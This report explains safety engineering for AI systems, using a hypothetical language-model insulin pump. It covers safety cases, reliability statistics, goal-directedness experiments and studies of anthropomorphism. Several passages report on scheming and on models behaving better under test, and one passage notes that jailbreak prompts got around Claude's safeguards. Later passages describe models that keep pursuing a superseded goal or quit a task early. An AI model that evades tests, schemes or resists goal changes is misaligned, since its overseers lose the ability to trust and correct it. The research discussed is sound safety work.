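Multiplying the three figures is correct only if the model, the limiter and the alarm fail independently. If someone types in the wrong body weight and the model and the limiter both use it, both could fail. If the alarm uses the same glucose sensor as the model, a loose sensor could cause the overdose and also stop the alarm from sounding. McDermid and colleagues call these common cause failures. The hospital therefore also needs to require a separately entered body weight for the limiter and a separate glucose sensor for the alarm.

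The description of the domain must also match how people really work. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of drug infusions in intensive care. Official procedure required a written prescription before a nurse started a drug, but in an emergency the nurse might start at once and the doctor would write the prescription later. A new system that would not run without an electronic prescription could delay urgent treatment, even though it followed the official procedure.

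The hospital also has to decide what happens when a patient leaves the domain. If staff stop the feeding to take a patient for a scan, insulin that was safe a few minutes earlier can become dangerous. The system needs a way to detect the change, such as a signal from the feeding pump, and a safe response, such as pausing the insulin and calling a nurse.

Different patients or users would invalidate different parts of the analysis:

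| Change | Effect on the old analysis | What the hospital must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Premature babies instead of adults | A 1 kg baby might need 0.05 units an hour, so an adult limit of 10 units would allow 200 times too much | The hazard, the dose limits, the alarm level and all tests of the model |
| A general ward with readings every four hours and one nurse for eight patients | A wrong rate can run four times as long, and help may arrive later | The definition of a hazardous rate, the tests of the model, and the time allowed for responding to an alarm |
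| Patients using the pump at home | Meals are irregular, and nobody trained is in the room | Nearly everything, including tests with the new users |

The model may make errors more often on the general ward even if it writes the same numbers as before. Some rates are harmless for one hour but dangerous for four, so more of its answers count as hazardous.

If the pump and the network are the same, the hospital can reuse its tests of the motor and its proof that the model has no permission to change the limiter. But if the developer releases a new version of the model, the hospital has to measure the error rate again, even if the ward, patients and nurses stay the same.

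### Parts made for reuse

Repeating this work for every use is expensive, so engineers have developed ways to reuse some of it. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars, allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", which is a part, such as a chip or a motor, designed without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car, such as how quickly another component will cut the power if the motor malfunctions. It then shows that the part is safe if those assumptions are true.

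The company that puts the part into a car must check the assumptions against the actual design. If one is false, it has to change the car or the part, or show that the difference doesn't matter. Engineers skipped such a check when they reused guidance software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket, and the software caused the loss of the first Ariane 5.

McDermid and colleagues have found this approach difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or just one or two to power the rear wheels. If a motor suddenly stopped, the effect could differ greatly between these layouts. Losing a single rear-axle motor would affect both rear wheels equally, whereas losing one on a front wheel might pull the car to the side. McDermid and colleagues say that accounting for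 the different layouts was more complex than analysing one actual design.

Their example comes from one team and one component, and chip makers do sell processors as safety elements out of context. The approach works best when a part has a narrow function and its assumptions concern conditions the buyer can measure, such as temperature and voltage. It was already difficult for the motor, which had a single function and about four layouts. A supplier of a general language model would need assumptions for dosing, legal advice, programming and everything else its customers might try. One assumption might be that the hospital's prompts resemble the model's training data, which the hospital usually can't see.

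### Can anyone test an undefined system?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a stronger claim in a 2024 paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, describes the paper on its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle* mainly as an explanation of why AGI became a dominant goal in AI. The "TESCREAL bundle" is a group of ideologies that Gebru and Torres believe inspired the pursuit of AGI.

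Gebru and Torres argue that engineers begin by defining what a system is for and its normal operating conditions. A system intended to do anything in any environment has no such conditions, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should stop trying to build AGI and instead build systems for well-defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures.

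The engineers are right that no set of tests could show that a system is safe for every possible use. But tests can reveal danger without a complete list of uses. If a general model often recommended lethal doses for ordinary patients, a hospital could reject it without knowing how well it gives legal advice.

Their argument is also weaker against existing models than against AGI. A particular version of a language model is already defined, and testers can run it as often as they like. Usually only its use is undefined. Once the hospital has defined the domain for its pump, it can test the model in that domain, which Khlaaf would allow. Gebru and Torres need further reasons to conclude that nobody should build general systems, and much of their paper gives such reasons, including the harm they think the pursuit of AGI already does.

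### Dangers that exist before anyone chooses a use

AI developers object to judging safety only by use. They think some abilities are dangerous whatever a model is for, and that they must look for these before releasing the model. McDermid and colleagues call this work "upstream" safety and the assessment of a particular use "downstream" safety.

McDermid and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that Google DeepMind's framework set "critical capability levels" in four areas: a model acquiring resources to run more copies of itself, helping people make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and greatly speeding up AI research. Developers test for such abilities with standard tasks and with red teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave.

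Downstream engineers can reply that an ability is not a hazard. McDermid and colleagues point out that a model able to work autonomously might use this ability only to make pictures of cats. Habli and colleagues note that instructions for making a biological weapon harm nobody unless someone has the intention and the materials to follow them.

This is a fair point about the definition of a hazard, but it gives a developer little reason to postpone the assessment. A company that releases a model to the public has already chosen a setting, which includes some people with bad intentions. It can't wait to learn how each of them intends to use the model. If it publishes the model's parameters, or if someone steals them, it can't withdraw the model later.

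Downstream assessment depends on some upstream work. The hospital's figure of one hazardous rate in 1,000 settings holds only if the model behaves on the ward as it did in the tests. If a model could recognise tests and behave better in them, the figure would be worthless, and the hospital would have little chance of discovering this on its own. Habli and colleagues are therefore concerned, in any setting, about models hiding their behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight, though they would not label such behaviour "safe" or "unsafe" in the abstract. They want developers to make sure, with high confidence, that a model does not do these things, and engineers to assess the risk of a particular use once they know the setting.

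Widespread use of the same model creates a further problem that no single hospital can detect. McDermid and colleagues ask what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport failed in the same way at the same time. They suggest that national AI regulators examine such shared failures and advise each industry's regulator, because a maritime regulator, for example, has neither the authority nor the staff to investigate risks outside shipping.

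Still, an upstream assessment can't replace a downstream one. A model could enter 40 instead of 4.0 on the pump even if its developer had shown convincingly that it can't help anyone build a weapon or break into a bank.

### Joining the two levels

Habli and colleagues try to combine both kinds of assessment in one safety case, which they call the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Its top level is an ethical argument about whether the benefits and risks are fairly shared. The ethical argument depends on a safety argument for the whole system, which for the pump would cover the model, the limiter, the alarm and the nurses. The system argument depends on evidence about the AI model. If developers adapted a general model for the purpose, the safety case can also include an argument about the general model's dangerous capabilities and the developer's safeguards against them.

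The most convincing example in their paper is close to the insulin pump. Researchers had used reinforcement learning to train a system to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The treatment included vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change in the dose can cause dangerously high or low blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The researchers classed a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute as large, and compared the system's recommendations with what clinicians had done in the same 2,160 cases:

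| Who or what chose the dose | Cases with a large change |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 3% |
| Original system | 35% |
| System after retraining | 8% |

Before retraining, the researchers added a penalty for large dose changes to the formula that the system learned to minimise. They also gave the system information about how much the dose had changed. The penalty linked training to a hazard that matters to clinicians, and Habli and colleagues want links of this kind throughout a safety case.

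The improvement is large, but the retrained system still made big changes nearly three times as often as the clinicians. The comparison measured only how often doses jumped, not whether patients would do better. More importantly for the dispute about general-purpose systems, the researchers trained this narrow model themselves, whereas a hospital that buys access to a commercial language model generally can't rewrite the objective its developer used in training.

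Habli and colleagues' example for general models is a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by British and American government institutes. The institutes examined the model's biological, cyber and software abilities and the strength of its safeguards. They found that specially written prompts could get round the safeguards and make the model help with harmful requests. Habli and colleagues do not trace these results to a hazard in any particular product, so the example does not test the link between the model and product levels.

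McDermid and colleagues suggest one way to make that connection. Upstream researchers would sort the ways general models go wrong into "deviation classes", and downstream engineers would ask how each class might appear in their own system. One class might be distributional shift, where a model is used in different conditions from those it was trained in. If a self-driving car moves from France to Germany, engineers would ask which road signs differ and whether those signs are large enough for the car to detect in time. For the pump, they might ask whether the developer trained the model mostly on American records, which give glucose in a different unit. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative, and engineers would still have to find out how often each deviation occurs.

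Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find more basic problems in the safety cases proposed by AI developers and their research partners. In these proposals, the argument that a finished model is safe to release usually rests on tests not finding dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, with tests as only one part of the argument. They would start the safety case at the beginning of development and update it until the system goes out of use.

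They also show that upstream researchers have not settled which hazards to consider. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. It is unclear whether a model that has learned the wrong goal counts as a hazard only when the damage reaches this size. If it does, the developer's safety case could be entirely correct even if the model killed a patient through the pump.

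Feakins and colleagues count derived safety requirements among the biggest challenges for advanced AI. Engineers in established industries can draw on standards when they set such requirements, but equivalent standards do not yet exist for the most capable AI models. The developer therefore has no agreed way to give the hospital a usable figure, such as the maximum of one hazardous rate in 1,000 settings.

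Existing upstream results don't easily provide one. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models, reported that a training method reduced "scheming" (secretly pursuing other goals) from over 10% to under 1% in their tests. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as a residual risk. But the hospital could not use this figure in its calculation, because it measures behaviour in the researchers' tests, not the proportion of hourly settings that would go wrong on a ward.

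Their own worked example covers two dangers: a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and a model that appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. It sets out controls during development, at release and afterwards. However, its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophe, and its evidence is published research by many groups. The example shows how to organise such an argument but does not test it on one model in one product.

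Companies that already want to use commercial models in dangerous settings also face the problem of secrecy. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) discuss using such models in clinical assistants and self-driving cars. They build on the BIG argument, but warn that developing these models can be too complex for established methods to handle, and they describe several of the problems as open. Downstream engineers normally expect to examine a design. With a closed model, they may have to rely on the developer's account of the training data and their own tests of the outputs.

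Using one AI model to check another does not necessarily solve the problem. Some upstream researchers propose using a trusted AI adviser to assess whether a more capable model can be trusted. McDermid and colleagues regard this as highly questionable, partly because two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar weaknesses. If the hospital replaced its simple limiter with a second language model, it could no longer assume that the check would miss only one in 100 of the first model's errors.

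Ibrahim Habli co-authored all four papers that try to connect the two levels, so their support for the approach is not independent. The papers still disagree on some points. McDermid and colleagues see promise in having a red team present regulators with a "risk case" against the developer's safety case, but Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence, among others, has already reviewed and rejected risk cases.

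The value of safety cases is also partly unproven, even outside AI. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who see little robust evidence that requiring safety cases makes industries safer, and they accept that organisations have mostly adopted them because the idea seems sensible. A review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues call for case studies of actual AI systems in different fields. For the pump, a useful case study would follow a single commercial model from the developer's tests to the dose that reaches the patient, and compare the predicted rate of dangerous errors with the rate on the ward.

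## Experiments on goal pursuit in AI models and on people's reactions to the word "agent"

Researchers have tested versions of predictions made by both sides of the dispute over the word "agent", mostly with toy tasks and invented stories. Someone who calls a language model an agent expects it to pursue the goal it receives, even when the work is long or tedious. The FAA expects human-sounding words to mislead the people who work with software.

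### Lack of ability and lack of pursuit

Suppose the language model at the syringe pump could request a second blood test whenever a glucose reading was doubtful, but rarely did. It might be unable to detect doubtful readings, or it might detect them and still not request a test. These two faults need different fixes, but they could produce the same number of wrong infusion rates.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, made an early attempt to measure goal pursuit in a language model. Their score is a ratio comparing how likely a policy is to come from a process that picks a random goal and optimises for it, with how likely it is to come from a less goal-directed process, such as picking actions at random. They trained a classifier (a program that sorts examples into groups) to estimate the ratio, starting with 10,000 small artificial worlds. The best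 clue was whether a policy stayed in place, which goal-directed policies did less often.

Xu and Rivera then further trained copies of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 Meta model, on maths problems. Some copies received feedback on every token and others on only one or ten random tokens, as a rough stand-in for a distant goal. The classifier could use the numbers that the copies computed internally to rank them by how sparse their feedback had been, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. This is not evidence that the copies with sparse feedback pursued anything more persistently, and Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary.

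Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from pursuit by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

Goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (capable − random)

"Actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the average result of acting at random, and "capable" is the result the model would get if it fully used its relevant abilities. For example, if random two-block towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring skill allows.

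To estimate what a model was "capable" of, the researchers tested each ability separately. They gave the models simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall and a measuring tool with a typical error of 10%. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks and could measure as often as it liked. In a separate test, it only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors from this test to simulate 10,000 attempts at the tower task and estimate how tall its towers would have been if it had measured as carefully there.

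The second task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The third also required the model to build these towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong and Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The fourth combined all these demands. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on the tasks, using 30 random starting points and three, four or five blocks.

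Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1, or full use, and their shortfall on the two measuring tasks was too small to be sure it was real. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. In another run, a model responded to a Wikipedia passage about language models by praising the explanation and declaring its task complete. Its shorter tower was 5.1 cm high, when 8.9 cm was possible.

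GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when told which blocks to use, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan. They therefore got lower scores for goal-directedness than less skilled models with similar results. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. When told to "really go for it", Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better but still fell well short of its abilities.

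Long conversations can also make language models less accurate, so the researchers led the Gemini models through the separate steps within one long conversation. The models usually did better this way than on the whole task, so length was not the main cause of their lower performance on the whole task.

The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to give short answers and finish quickly, and a model that measures each block once may be pursuing those aims well. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies, so the results are weak evidence about the reasoning models that companies now sell for long tasks.

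### A useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model had to navigate simulated mazes with the whole map in its prompt. It chose the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was probably responding to the position of the goal and not just following a habit such as moving right.

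In some mazes, a locked door blocked the route and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. At the pump, a model might similarly react to a laboratory result that usually matters but is irrelevant to this patient's insulin.

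The researchers also trained a second program to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where in the maze the model represented the walls, the goal and itself. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on this reconstructed map, so many of its failures might come from a faulty picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

There are reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. A faulty map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real maze better than they fitted the reconstructed one. Altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer of the network at once. The reconstructed map may partly reflect the limits of the second program rather than what guided the model.

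The researchers found the best moves with A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm that never takes a wrong step in such a maze. A\* would get a perfect score for pursuing the goal, but nobody would hold it morally responsible for its route. List, Véliz and Keshet disagree about beliefs, sentience and commitment, so a behavioural score can't settle whether a language model is a moral agent.

### Where a model's goal comes from at each step

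List's account of control suggests testing whether changing a goal-like state inside a model changes its action. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, ran a similar test on Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model from 2024. They gave it 253 programming jobs of two to four steps each, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found that the next step was represented in the combined output of 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position.

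Three tokens before the model began to write a step, the researchers could convert this output into a matching description of the step about 90% of the time. When they copied the output from a Python job into an unfinished C++ program, the model wrote the same operation in C++, using different code, in up to 96% of cases. These figures are somewhat high because the AI model that judged the matches gave credit for partial matches.

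This is stronger evidence of goal-like states than the "space neurons" that List cites, because the state concerns what the model will do, and changing it changed the action. But the researchers had listed every step in the prompt, so they showed that the model represents an assigned step, not that it wants anything. The model could also still do most of the task when the researchers cut off the 122 heads from the instructions. Its performance dropped sharply only when they cut off 250.

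Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly looks back at the instructions and at what it has already written to work out what remains to be done, rather than carrying its goal forward as it writes. If they are right, any text in front of the model could affect which goal it pursues. An experiment in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) fits this account. Models in a number-guessing game had to keep a target without stating it, so they had no written target to look back at, and they often changed it between turns.

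In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), text from another model misled the tested models. They managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to cut emissions. The researchers measured "goal drift", which for a fully invested fund is the share of its money in the wrong stocks. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, drifted over 30 steps. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, all from 2025, showed almost no drift.

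The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund after GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. A hospital could create the same situation by upgrading the pump's model during a patient's stay and giving the new model a record of the old one's decisions. The hospital should test the new model on records with mistakes as well as on clean ones.

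Some models also kept pursuing a goal after it had been replaced. Once the models had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning continued to pursue profit, although Claude usually switched to the new goal when it used reasoning.

Small changes in a prompt's wording sometimes affected behaviour. GPT-5-mini drifted less when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held, so unclear instructions had caused some of the apparent drift. By contrast, *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports that two models each kept the same type of outcome across four rewordings of prompts that gave them no set task. The experiment covered 320 runs in four public-service settings. But the types were broad, such as finishing after reading the records or running out of turns without writing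 a file, so two wordings could produce different doses at the pump and still lead to the same type of outcome.

Pursuing a goal steadily is only as safe as the goal itself. Menon and colleagues also simulated an emergency room in which models were instructed to treat insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. The experiment is a reasonable test of whether a model follows instructions under pressure, but a model that "drifted" was responding to medical need and would be safer for uninsured patients.

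### Does a human-sounding description raise trust?

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, list 21 concerns about treating AI systems as human-like. They point out that ordinary grammar can encourage this. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb makes the software look like a speaker who means something. As a compromise, they suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that can act with some independence towards goals that people have set.

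Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether human-like language makes people trust a product more. They invented eight pairs of products, including two self-driving vehicles and two online health services, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product. The 954 participants saw one product from each pair described in human-like language and the other in plain language, assigned at random. They then answered one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more for themselves, and which they thought would give better results.

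Overall, participants were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like description. In the first of two studies, the human-like description of self-driving vehicles used verbs of agency, the kind of language closest to calling software an agent. When asked which version they would trust for themselves, participants chose that one 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

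Words about thinking, such as "know" or "decide", did have a small effect in that study. Across two pairs of products, participants chose the human-like version for their own use about 57% of the time. In the second study, Inie and colleagues used each kind of language for different products, and they concluded that the combination of product and language mattered more than human-like language alone.

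These results count against the simple claim that personification makes people trust software more. The data included several thousand choices, so a large general effect would probably have appeared. However, participants compared short advertisements for products that did not exist. Nobody relied on a wrong answer, so the experiment could not show whether human-like language makes people worse at noticing errors. It also did not test the FAA's concern that people will expect software to fail as a human would.

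The description may also matter less than how the software behaves. Freire and colleagues argue that fluent language gives the impression of a mind, and that people may keep that impression even when they know they are talking to a computer. If so, renaming the pump's "dosing agent" a "rate calculator" might change little while its screen still displays "I'm worried about this patient."

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, notes that most research on trust is about systems that recommend or inform. When software acts, its user also has to judge whether it should have acted. A nurse who would prefer the plainly described pump in a survey might still leave an infusion running at the wrong rate because the pump had already started it.

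### Who gets the blame?

The FAA also fears that a personified system will look like something that could be responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested how people divide responsibility when nobody knows who caused a mistake. Participants read about a person who processed bank loans with one teammate, either an AI or another person, and whose team made an error, such as discriminating against applicants. They rated how responsible the first person was, from 0 to 100, and in some versions imagined being that person.

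The effect size in the table, *d*, is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Study and number of participants | Human whom participants rated | Rating with AI teammate | Rating with human teammate | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302) | Themselves | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602), serious harm | Someone else | 66 | 51 | 0.71 |
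| 2, minor harm | Someone else | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296) | Themselves | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601) | Someone else | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Themselves | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

Participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI, even if that meant taking more responsibility themselves. They saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and this perception, unlike their views about whether the AI had a mind, statistically accounted for much of the effect. The pattern resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. For example, a nurse working with an AI system might be blamed more for an overdose than one working with a human colleague, even if she had no more control over the dose.

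Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a person, so they did not test whether calling the same AI a teammate rather than a tool changes whom people blame. People still held the human responsible when the AI was described as a member of the team, which seems to contradict the FAA, but the researchers' explanation could support the FAA's concern. If people blame the human because the AI seems to lack autonomy, a word that makes the AI seem more autonomous might shift some of the blame to the AI. All four studies used bank loans, and the researchers did not register their predictions and analysis plans in advance.

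What the AI does in a story can matter much more than these effects. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) swapped the parts that a human and an AI played. In one version, with about 140 participants, the average blame rating was 74 for the AI and 50 for the human. After the swap, it was 26 for the AI and 94 for the human. In each part, the human received at least 20 points more blame than the AI. The participants evidently blamed the AI a good deal but did not treat it as a full substitute for a responsible person.

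People who answer such questions at home don't have to deal with alarms, other patients or a dose to correct. A more direct test of the FAA's claim would put nurses in a simulated ward with identical pump software, called "dosing agent" for half of them and "rate calculator" for the rest. The software would set a wrong rate at some point, and the researchers would record whether each nurse stopped it in time. If 80% of nurses caught the error under the name "rate calculator" and 70% under "dosing agent", the study would need about 290 nurses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The difference would be large enough to justify that many nurses, because it would raise the share of wrong rates reaching the patient by half, from 20% to 30%.

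## How reliable a system must be to work alone, and what tests of AI models show

When a language model sets the rate of an insulin pump, a nurse watching the pump will catch some of its wrong rates, and the limiter and the alarm will stop others. If the model works alone, nothing catches its errors, so it has to be as reliable as the model, nurse, limiter and alarm would have been together. Several industries have agreed on figures for this level of reliability, and a hospital can calculate how much testing it would need before it could believe that a model meets them.

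### Targets for safety equipment and aircraft

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, grades safety functions by "safety integrity level", or SIL. A safety function is a job such as stopping the pump when the patient's glucose falls too low. If the function rarely has to act, its grade depends on the probability that it fails on a demand, meaning an occasion when it is needed. If it acts more than once a year or works continuously, its grade depends on how often it fails dangerously per hour. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give the ranges per demand, and a chart by the equipment maker PR electronics gives both sets:

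| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The invented target for the insulin pump allowed one case of dangerously low glucose in 10 million hourly settings, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. A model that set a hazardous insulin rate once in 1,000 hours, with nothing to stop it, would fail 100 times too often to meet even the lowest level, SIL 1.

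Airliners have a stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that if one critical system just met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. They did not think the target unreasonable, because an aircraft has many critical systems.

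They also pointed out that the target excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, paraphrased aviation's software standard of the time. They said it required a very low probability of failure, recognised that nobody could prove this had been achieved, and accepted other, insufficient evidence instead. Some people called the paraphrase a caricature.

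The safety integrity levels (SILs) have a similar weakness. IEC 61508 recommends stricter development practices for higher levels, but Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that users of the standard still disagreed about what following those practices showed about the finished system. A supplier may therefore describe software as "built to SIL 3" when nobody has measured how often it fails. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, but also says that such high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

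### The rule of three

If a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability that it completes *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli (1993) base their analysis on this formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

A tester who has seen no failures can use it to work out how unreliable the system might still be. She rejects any value of *p* that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value she can't reject satisfies:

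(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model sets a hazardous rate less than once in 10,000 settings, she needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, she needs about 47,000 in total.

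The same reasoning applies to hourly failure rates. To show that a system meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a tester would have to run it for 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one machine, or about 340 years with 1,000 machines.

Correcting faults during the tests doesn't help enough. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures of a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed it after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total time on test rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that cause failures less often and take longer to find. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can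 also introduce a new fault, so strictly the count of trials without a failure has to start again after each one.

Even if a developer's methods have always produced reliable models, that record gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for someone who starts with no opinion, the probability that the next project will succeed after *n* successes in *n* projects is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten would give 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance that the next model misses its target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that someone established that the old ones met the target.

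### Why the trials must resemble real use

Time is less of an obstacle to testing the insulin pump than to testing an aircraft. Flight control software commonly processes ten or more inputs a second, whereas the pump's model sets one rate an hour, so a computer can work through years of settings in a day. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers could measure very high reliability in a slow system if they could run it much faster than it runs in use. If the model takes two seconds to set a rate, 1,000 copies could produce 30 million rates in about 17 hours, enough to test the pump's target of one in 10 million.

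Somebody would then have to decide which of the 30 million rates were hazardous. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made very large tests feasible, which made other doubts more important. One is whether testers can trust the "oracle", whatever judges the answers. No hospital has enough pharmacists to check 30 million rates, so a program would have to do it. If that program confused the two units for glucose in the same way as the model, it would approve all the resulting errors.

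The test cases also have to be typical of the ward. Suppose 2% of real settings come just after an interruption in a patient's feeding, and the model gets half of these wrong. Its true error rate is then at least 1 in 100. If the testers took all their cases from patients with uninterrupted feeding, the model could pass 30 million trials and still have that error rate when it starts work on the ward.

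In other kinds of engineering, testers can often make up for missing cases by applying more stress than a product will meet in use. A shelf that holds 200 kg will almost certainly hold 50 kg. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software rarely allows this inference, because its failures are caused by particular combinations of events rather than by excessive load. They also knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The hospital therefore needs test cases sampled from its own records, in the proportions in which they occur, with extra samples of any rare case that could be fatal.

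Their argument sets no fixed limit on what testing can show, although people often cite it as if it did. In 2011 they objected to readers who credited them with a limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The reliability that can be shown depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. It may be possible to show that a calculation with ten inputs is reliable enough, but not a conversation in ordinary language, because testers can list the situations that the calculation will meet.

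### What an independent safeguard buys

Testing an entire system to one failure in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials. Two parts that fail for unrelated reasons could reach the same figure at much lower cost. Suppose the model sets a hazardous rate once in 100 settings, and the limiter lets through one hazardous rate in 1,000. The patient receives a hazardous rate only if both fail:

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

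A few thousand trials of each part would be enough to check figures of this size. Even a mediocre model can therefore be part of a fairly safe system, which is why engineers care so much about whether a model works alone or under supervision.

But suppose that 10% of the model's errors also defeat the limiter, perhaps because both use the same wrong body weight. The limiter works as before on the other 90%:

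1/100 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/990

The system is now about 100 times worse than the first calculation suggested. A better limiter would hardly help, because even if it stopped every error in the other 90%, the result would still be 1 in 1,000. The table shows how quickly shared causes come to dominate:

| Share of the model's errors that also defeat the limiter | Hazardous rates that reach the patient |
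|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,100 |
| 10% | 1 in 990 |

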